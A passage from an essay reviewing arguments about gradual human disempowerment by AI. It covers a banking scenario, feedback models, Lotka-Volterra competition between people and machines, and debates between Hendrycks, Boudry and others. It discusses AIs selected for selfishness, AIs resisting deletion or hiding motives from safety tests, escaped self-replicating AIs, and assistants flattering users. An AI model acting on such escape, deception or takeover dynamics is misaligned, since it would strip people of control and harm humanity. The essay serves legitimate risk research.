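AI could remove even this limited protection. AI systems can write songs and arguments, pass them to other AIs and act on them. A belief that people should have no children could then keep spreading after its human followers had died out. Cultural change could also become much faster, leaving people less time to see how a new idea affects those who adopt it.

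In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson criticises most of the paper but accepts that culture would lose an old constraint. He doubts that the result would be as bad as the paper suggests. AIs might supply most culture, but people with money would still choose what to consume. Those who chose badly would visibly suffer and lose status, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

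That is a good answer to ideas that do quick and obvious harm. It is weaker if the harm takes decades, or if people who accept the ideas live comfortably. Someone who leaves every political decision to an AI may look no worse off than a neighbour who doesn't.

### A chain from banks to voters

Suppose a bank's AI approves business loans in seconds, while a loan officer takes a day. Other banks adopt similar systems, and their managers soon stop reviewing individual loans. The systems lend more readily to highly automated companies because those companies repay most reliably, so businesses that employ people find it harder to borrow.

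Suppose banks use AI to make a million decisions a day on business loans. The regulator cannot read them all, so it uses its own AI to find and summarise problems. Inspectors still decide what to do, but only about the problems in the summaries. Business owners ask their AI assistants why the bank refused them. Each gets a plausible answer about one application, and nobody notices that thousands of similar businesses have had the same answer. Politicians hear few complaints and relax the rules. Ten years later, hardly anyone knows how to assess a loan, and switching off the AI would cut off credit to half the economy.

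| Stage | What people lose | How they could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Banks delegate lending | A say in which businesses grow | Managers can set limits, and customers can change banks |
| The regulator relies on AI | An independent view of the banks | Legislators can ban lending systems that inspectors cannot examine |
| AI informs the public | The knowledge that others have the same problem | Journalists and courts can demand the records |
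| The economy depends on automated lending | The ability to go back without a crisis | Banks can train loan officers again and replace the AI in stages |

Every AI in this example does its job, and none seeks power. One manager can change course at the first stage, but by the last stage doing so takes a national programme lasting years.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) helps explain why the managers stop checking. It treats the use of AI as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Everyone benefits if people check what AI produces, because they can then trust one another's work, but each person saves effort by not checking.

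Governments have begun to delegate too, at least in name. Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister, according to *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a post by one of the paper's authors. The government built Diella with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models, and first used it as a chatbot for online public services. Diella's ministerial title alone is weak evidence of lost influence, since it doesn't show how much it decides.

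### Whether the losses would keep growing

Losses can reinforce one another without ending in total disempowerment. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence on a scale of 100, and each point lost causes a further loss of g points elsewhere. If g is below 1, the total loss is

**10 × (1 + g + g² + …) = 10/(1 − g)**

If g is 0.5, people lose 20 points altogether, and if it is 0.9, they lose all 100. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think g is above zero, but they do not estimate its size. Even with a low g, people could eventually lose everything if each new generation of AI caused another loss and people never recovered from the earlier ones.

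Davidson asks why, if things start out good, the same links would not keep them good. In the calculation, if g were 0.5, people who regained 10 points would end up regaining 20. If people kept most of the world's wealth, they could use it to pay for the culture they wanted and to influence the state. So the feedback argument works only if people first lose some influence and fail to regain it.

Davidson does not think the loss of wages would be enough, because he expects all income to go to owners of capital, who would still be human. Another co-author of the paper replied that the first serious loss might be cultural, if people came to believe they should give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition could push culture in that direction even while people remained rich, but he doubted that the change would be disastrous unless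 the AIs were misaligned.

### Whether people's own AIs would warn them

Suppose each person has a truthful, highly capable AI that serves their interests. In the banking example, these assistants could share information, tell business owners about the pattern and help them organise. If everyone had this kind of help, people would seem unlikely to end up in a disaster that nobody wanted.

Davidson thinks this objection is especially strong for the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. They would want to keep their power, their AIs would tell them if they were about to lose it, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He can imagine technically aligned AI disempowering everyone, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

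Defenders of the argument reply that those who hold back are at a disadvantage when they compete. For example, two rival companies might each tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible, but only the second insists that people stay in charge. If this slows the second company down, it loses to a company whose people are no longer in charge.

But the second company wouldn't have to slow down much. Its owners could let the AI make every daily decision and insist only on owning the profits and deciding how to use them. Competition gives people a reason to stop managing companies, but not to give up owning them.

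The reply from competition works only if a faithful AI performs about as well as any other. If ensuring that its AI is faithful sets the second company back 10 per cent just once, the company remains 90 per cent of its rival's size. If it falls another 10 per cent behind each year, it is down to 35 per cent after ten years and 10 per cent after 22. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, so the reply is plausible but unproven.

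Holding back from using AI can also be an advantage. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a negotiation experiment in which AI acted as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that negotiated for its user. In games with the delegate, people who negotiated without help gained 0.218 on average, while those who used it gained 0.201. The delegate increased what the group could gain, but much of the benefit went to people other than its user. Holding back may be riskier in a market where slow companies go bankrupt.

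Another reply is that AI delegates would serve people and institutions with very unequal power. A business owner's assistant would face a bank's AI with far more computing power and private data. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested whether helping a user can disempower someone else, using small simulated grids that an assistant shared with its user and a bystander. The bystander lost some ability to act in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. These are toy worlds, but they show that an AI can serve one person faithfully and still harm others. *Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open how to empower users whose interests conflict.

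Experiments with AI representatives give mixed results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes simulated delegates that learned how absent voters tended to vote and produced results in line with full turnout. In another experiment, delegates played on participants' behalf in a game that required contributions to avoid a shared loss. Participants' gains were very unequal, and most said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. *Habermolt* (2026), which examines a platform where AIs deliberate for their users, warns that delegates could misrepresent people and distort decisions while participation appeared broad.

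Kulveit adds that the AIs inside a government or company would serve the institution, and not necessarily the people who nominally run it. He gives the example of Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how it is spent. Another commenter objects that English kings did not lose power without noticing. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but also suggests that people with power notice when they are losing it and resist.

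Unequal delegates are therefore a serious problem for ordinary people but a much smaller one for those at the top. This reply gives good reason to fear that power will become concentrated, but less reason to think everyone will lose it.

Another reply is that people's preferences could change. Kulveit notes that economists usually treat consumers' preferences as given, although culture largely forms them. People with hardly any money can already influence billionaires through anonymous social media accounts. An AI assistant that gives users what they want may not warn them if they have come to dislike warnings or no longer mind losing control.

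Davidson answers that people would own the AIs that made the culture. A commenter added that Voltaire's witty attacks on the established order were popular even with aristocrats, who might have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered them but had few to choose from. With AI, a group with only 1 per cent of the resources might produce material as entertaining as everyone else's, so people who wanted to hear the case for human control could. This is a good reason to doubt that the side with the most AIs would automatically win an argument, but it doesn't help if people don't want to hear the case.

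Some evidence suggests that people like assistants that do not serve them well. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might have distorted their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trained its assistants to maximise such ratings might teach them to flatter users instead of warning them.

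Davidson relied on this kind of change when he tried to make the best case for the paper. In his scenario, people choose AIs that play down the danger, and companies stop selling the ones that don't. People come to think it is fine for AIs to spend resources on their own projects, until more than 99 per cent of what AIs produce goes to those projects. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

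One of the paper's authors described an even simpler possibility, in which a leader knowingly accepts a deal that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI takes over. He might agree even if an honest assistant explained the terms perfectly.

This is the most persuasive reply because it doesn't require any assistant to lie or fail. But nearly everyone with power would have to accept such a deal or stop caring about the future. A minority that kept truthful AIs and invested its money could maintain its share of the world's wealth, although it could not stop everyone else from giving away theirs.

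### Institutions that never served everyone

Some critics reject the first step of the argument. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes institutions are aligned with people well enough for corrections to work. If people have already become less able to recognise problems and act together, the starting point is worse than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and AI is only part of the cause.

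The paper makes the more modest claim that AI threatens whatever alignment exists now, and even bad governments have some. A reader of Davidson's notes observed that terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributed this to the governments' need for people's work.

The critics' point matters more for choosing a remedy. If a company already ignores the law because nobody enforces it, rules about AI will not solve the problem. Poor enforcement would also make the later stages of the banking example harder to stop.

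### Choosing to give up control

People might also hand decisions to AI because it makes better ones. Davidson points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to well-aligned AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks how much worse a public service we should accept to keep people involved, if AI became better than people at running a central bank or distributing welfare. It also suggests that AI could give people more influence, by making the law cheaper to use.

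Delegation is not wrong in itself. A patient gives up control to a surgeon for a few hours, but she chose the surgeon and can choose another next time. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it.

Davidson expects that a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and respond, so he would rather work on faster dangers first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is much more pessimistic. He expects people to grant AIs more and more power voluntarily, even if each AI is aligned with its user and developer, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive long afterwards.

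Both could be right about the early stages. Each decision to delegate might be voluntary and easy to reverse, even though many such decisions together are not. A bank that dismisses its loan officers can hire them back next month, but if every bank goes without them for ten years, few trained loan officers will be left to hire.

Corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, would help with this problem because it would not resist. A commenter in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that it would solve the problem, but people would still have to agree to intervene and be able to live with the results. In the banking example, the AI would stop lending as soon as someone told it to, and half the economy would lose its credit.

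### What researchers have measured

Waiting for problems to appear is safe only if people can see them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the decline in their influence until after they have given up their authority. It adds that the idea of such a decline still needs a formal definition, even for military AI alone.

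How much people use AI is a poor guide to how much influence they have lost. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes, a programmer who uses AI to write all her code may have gained influence. The post suggests combining usage figures with interviews and other social research.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, proposes three measures that could apply to many kinds of decision. All three concern decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a question if they agree. A coalition is minimal if it needs all its members. The measures are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

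On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten possible groups of three that could do so. If AIs replace two members, only one of those ten groups is entirely human. If AIs replace a third, the two remaining people need an AI's vote to decide anything, while the three AIs form a majority by themselves.

Moon and Boudreaux also describe how people can keep their votes but lose influence because AI controls which options reach the board. This happens to the inspectors in the banking example. Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. As described, that coalition could be one human dictator, so it matters who is in it as well as how many coalitions there are.

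*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI. Its measure is

**disempowerment = what the person could achieve alone − what the person can expect to achieve with the AI**

The model compares what a person could have achieved alone with what they can expect with the AI, judging both by the person's original goals. Someone who could have achieved 100 alone but can expect only 90 with the AI has lost 10. As the AI's influence grows, people can end up securing less by ignoring it. The paper leaves for later work cases where the AI changes what the person wants, although that is the main concern about culture.

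Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, have made the largest measurement of real use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, and a second rated how seriously each of the rest might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a separate check, more than 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

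The most common severe problem was a risk that the AI would distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. This occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent messages that the AI had written and later regretted it.

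The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, such risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but one possibility is that the kinds of people who gave ratings may have changed.

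These rates are low, though at 100 million conversations a day even 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 conversations a day. They probably underestimate actual harm, because most people who regret taking advice don't tell the chatbot later. But a study of single conversations can't show whether people are losing influence over companies or governments. None of this research follows a loss from one part of society to another, so nobody has yet measured g, even roughly.

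## Whether humans could be displaced as one species displaces another

One species can drive out another without attacking it, by using up what both need. Machines might do the same to people, who could then lose their land and food as well as their influence. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, trace the idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us.

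### Competitive exclusion

Competitive exclusion is the ecological principle that two species limited by the same resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s, the Russian biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* together on the same food, and one died out. When he paired the losing species with a third that fed in a different part of the tube, both survived.

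The standard model of this process is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. The following version adapts the form in *Graphical Analysis of Lotka-Volterra Competition Model*, with H for the number of people and M for the number of machines:

**dH/dt = rₕ × H × [1 − (H + αM)/Kₕ]**

**dM/dt = rₘ × M × [1 − (M + βH)/Kₘ]**

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change, and rₕ and rₘ are their growth rates when resources are plentiful. Kₕ is the number of people the Earth could support if there were no machines, and Kₘ is the number of machines it could support if there were no people. α is the number of people who could have lived on the resources each machine uses. If α is 0.5, each machine uses what would have supported half a person. β is the number of machines that could have run on the resources each person uses.

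Suppose machines have filled the world and only a few people remain. The machines use what αKₘ people would need, so if that is more than Kₕ, the human population shrinks. Machines can spread through a world full of people only if βKₕ is less than Kₘ. People therefore disappear, whatever the starting numbers, if

**αKₘ > Kₕ and βKₕ < Kₘ**

For example, suppose the Earth could support 10 billion people or 40 billion machines, α is 0.5 and β is 1. Forty billion machines would then use as many resources as 20 billion people. If rₕ is 2 per cent a year and machines quickly fill any room that people leave, a population of 8 billion people falls to about 2.3 billion after 50 years, 800 million after 100 and 105 million after 200. The table shows how changing one number at a time affects the outcome.

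| Change to the example | αKₘ and Kₕ, in billions | βKₕ and Kₘ, in billions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 > 10 | 10 < 40 | People disappear |
| Each machine takes less from people (α = 0.2) | 8 < 10 | 10 < 40 | Both survive, with 2.5 billion people |
| Each person keeps out more machines (β = 5) | 20 > 10 | 50 > 40 | Depends on the starting numbers and growth rates |
| The Earth can support only 8 billion machines | 4 < 10 | 10 > 8 | Machines disappear |

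The condition does not include growth rates. According to lecture notes from West Virginia University, growth rates affect which species wins only when each can keep the other out. AIs that copied themselves very fast would usually displace people sooner, but speed alone would not determine whether they displaced people at all.

### Applying the equations to people and machines

In the equations, each population only harms the other. This does not describe the present, because people build and power the machines, which help people in return. The model would start to fit once machines could mine, manufacture and repair everything they needed by themselves.

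Machines need land for power. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. If a solar farm averages 20 watts per square metre, a machine that uses a kilowatt needs 50 square metres, so α is only about 0.025 for land. That gives people little protection if there are enough machines, since forty would take up as much land as one person's crops. Taking all the cropland that 10 billion people would need would require 400 billion machines, which would use about 20 times as much power as humanity uses now. If the solar farms were built in deserts first, α would be smaller still.

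The model assumes that the competition coefficients, α and β, and both carrying capacities stay constant, according to lecture notes from the University of Northern British Columbia. This is unrealistic for technology, because better machines could use poorer land and better farming could feed more people. The model also leaves out property, law and deliberate resistance, so it is useful for working out what displacement would require, but not for predicting whether it will happen.

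### How selection could erode regard for people

People could stop machines from taking their land by building ones that respected human needs. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that such machines would tend to lose out to others. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection, and argues that AIs will meet them all:

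1. Variation: AIs differ, because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different uses.
2. Retention: new AIs resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse designs and data, and because AIs can copy or imitate one another.
3. Differential fitness: some AIs spread more than others.

Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish AIs. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. An AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught. People are also less likely to switch off an AI that a company relies on every day than one that is easy to switch off.

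Caring about people can therefore put an AI at a disadvantage. Suppose half of all AIs take care not to harm people, and this slows them down slightly, so that each round of copying multiplies their number by 1.9 and the number of the others by 2. The careful AIs' share would fall from 50 per cent to 37 per cent after ten rounds and to 0.6 per cent after 100.

In nature, altruism can survive because animals return favours, help relatives or belong to groups that do better when their members cooperate. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect us from AIs. AIs would benefit from returning our favours only while we had something to offer. They would be more like one another than like us, and he notes that we are more closely related to cows than to AIs. All-AI groups would also do better than mixed groups once humans contributed nothing.

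But people can change which AIs spread. Suppose that, in the example, they find and delete a tenth of the careless AIs in each round. The careless ones then multiply by only 1.8 per round, and their share falls below 1 per cent after 100 rounds. Regard for people survives if the penalty for lacking it outweighs its disadvantage.

Hendrycks expects competition to keep the penalty too small. As evidence, he cites developers' move from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules they could inspect, to systems they understand much less well. This shows that developers gave up transparency for capability, but not that they preferred systems with less regard for people. He accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

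### Breeding AIs and letting them run wild

Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not breeding from aggressive ones. People similarly decide which AIs to develop and release, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through unguided competition between models. Market competition need not make products more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and air travel has become much safer.

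Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI can be dangerous, because the result depends on what the breeders want. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select the most lethal AIs.

It also depends on what the breeders can detect. A dog does not know to hide its temper from a breeder, but some AI models appear to recognise safety tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had them, so deception cannot explain where they came from. That is a good answer to a purely evolutionary argument. But if ordinary training produced such motives, breeders who could not detect them might select for AIs that hid them well.

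Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens without human control. They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich that AI is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. In a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object that breeding AIs for greater intelligence, unlike breeding cows for more milk, closes the intelligence gap that lets people control what they breed. Boudry answers that chess programs play far better than any human and are still easy to control. But a chess program acts only within a game, so it is weak evidence that people could control an agent that can use money and computers in the outside world.

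Müller and colleagues also note that anyone can copy and modify openly released models, so no central breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that dogs never had a central breeder either, and he is right that having many breeders is different from having none. But if one breeder released an AI that could copy itself and find its own computing power, thousands of careful breeders could not undo the mistake.

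Boudry expects that AIs will eventually reproduce in this way, through accident or malice, which would end their domestication. Such AIs might keep some of the docility people bred into them, as feral dogs do. But attempts to delete them would favour those best at escaping deletion, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, rather than a human defeat, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

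This comparison is reassuring only while AIs need us. A parasite dies if it kills all its hosts, but a self-sufficient competitor loses nothing when its rival disappears. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but adds that escaped AIs, unlike our ancestors, would face opposition from well-behaved AIs. This is a good reply if the well-behaved AIs stay loyal and are at least as capable as the escaped ones.

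Domestication could also end gradually if AIs designed their successors and people approved designs they could not assess. Boudry and Friederich argue that highly intelligent AIs would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Such planning would weaken the case for expecting AIs to evolve selfishness, but AIs that planned their expansion could still displace people, just as farmers, who also plan, have displaced much wildlife.

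There is no agreed way to tell when an AI system has moved from evolving under human selection, as in breeding, to evolving as organisms do in an ecosystem. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds that regulators can use. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against serious or irreversible damage.

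### Whether machines would make the Earth unliveable

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make the stronger claim that self-sufficient machines would eventually change the Earth until nothing could live on it. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which sets out the theory, says that evolutionary pressure would push such machines to expand and that nobody could, even in principle, build a version compatible with life.

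According to this argument, machines could displace humans because machines and living things need different conditions. Making computer chips requires extreme heat, for example, and many chips run best in the cold, while people can tolerate only a narrow range of temperatures. If some machines happened to change their surroundings in ways that helped machines last or multiply, those machines would become more common. Over time, the planet would suit machines better and living things worse, even if no AI wanted this.

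*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, concludes that any attempt to use artificial general intelligence would eventually end all carbon-based life. *The convergent dynamic we missed* limits the argument to machines made of standardised parts rather than living tissue.

One objection is that natural selection needs variation, and machines can copy information almost perfectly. A 256-bit checksum, a short code used to check a file, would miss a random copying error only about once in 10⁷⁷. An AI that wanted to preserve its goals would have a reason to use such checks. Checksums would not prevent every change, because hardware wears out and machines may learn or redesign themselves, but they make it much harder to show that harmful drift is unavoidable.

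Another objection is that machines might move into space, where they would have more room and energy. Ellen replies that some would stay on Earth, and that these would be enough to end human civilisation. That is possible, but only if nothing restrained them.

More basically, the argument predicts the direction of change but not how strong the pressure towards it would be. Machines might last longer in air without oxygen, because metal would not rust, but painting the metal is far easier than changing the atmosphere. They could also confine any extreme temperatures they needed to factories. Industrial heating of the Earth is a more convincing danger, because it would happen even if the machines gained nothing from it. Critics therefore say that Landry and Ellen have at most shown that safety would be very difficult in practice, not logically impossible. Ellen answers that practical impossibility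 would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is a fair point about policy, but the argument has not established practical impossibility either.

### Gorillas and cattle

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the possibility that AI could leave us in the position of gorillas, which are stronger than people but whose survival depends on human choices. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry objects that such comparisons assume AIs will share our evolved desire for dominance. He is right that intelligence alone does not imply that desire, but most farmers and miners who cleared gorillas' forests wanted the land or what was under it, not dominance over gorillas.

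Gorillas also show that a stronger species may spare a weaker one. Mountain gorillas number only a little over a thousand, but their population has grown since the 1980s because people have protected them and tourists pay to see them. An AI with a small preference for human survival might protect us similarly. Humanity would then survive, though perhaps in very small numbers, in whatever territory the AI left us.

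There are about 1.5 billion cattle because people want their meat, milk and labour. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. Boudry and Friederich report that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the total mass of mammals. Being useful has made cattle far more numerous than gorillas, but it has not given them control over their lives. Their owners decide when they breed, what they eat and when they die.

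If machines kept people for their usefulness, people might be numerous without being free, and they would depend on staying useful, as working horses did. If machines spared people out of concern for them, people could survive without being useful, but only as long as that concern lasted. Unlike animals, people are designing the more powerful party and can still try to determine how it will treat them.

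### When machines would displace people

To displace humans as one species displaces another, machines would first have to reproduce without people. As long as they needed human miners, builders or engineers, a collapse in the human population would reduce the number of machines too.

The machines' needs would also have to overlap with ours enough, given their numbers, for αKₘ to exceed Kₕ. Machines that lived mainly in space or in deserts might never meet this condition. A huge number of machines on farmland could meet it even if each took very little.

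Perhaps nobody could restrain the competition. But if governments or an alliance of AIs punished any machine that took what people needed, regard for people could survive. A single dominant AI could also stop the competition, but what happened to people would then depend on its goals rather than on selection.

Finally, displacement would require that people have no protected territory. At the present amount of cropland per person, feeding 10 billion people would take about 20 million square kilometres, or 13 per cent of the Earth's land. If machines stayed out of an area that size, people could keep growing food there however many machines there were elsewhere. But someone would have to defend the area, and heat from the machines' industry would still reach it.
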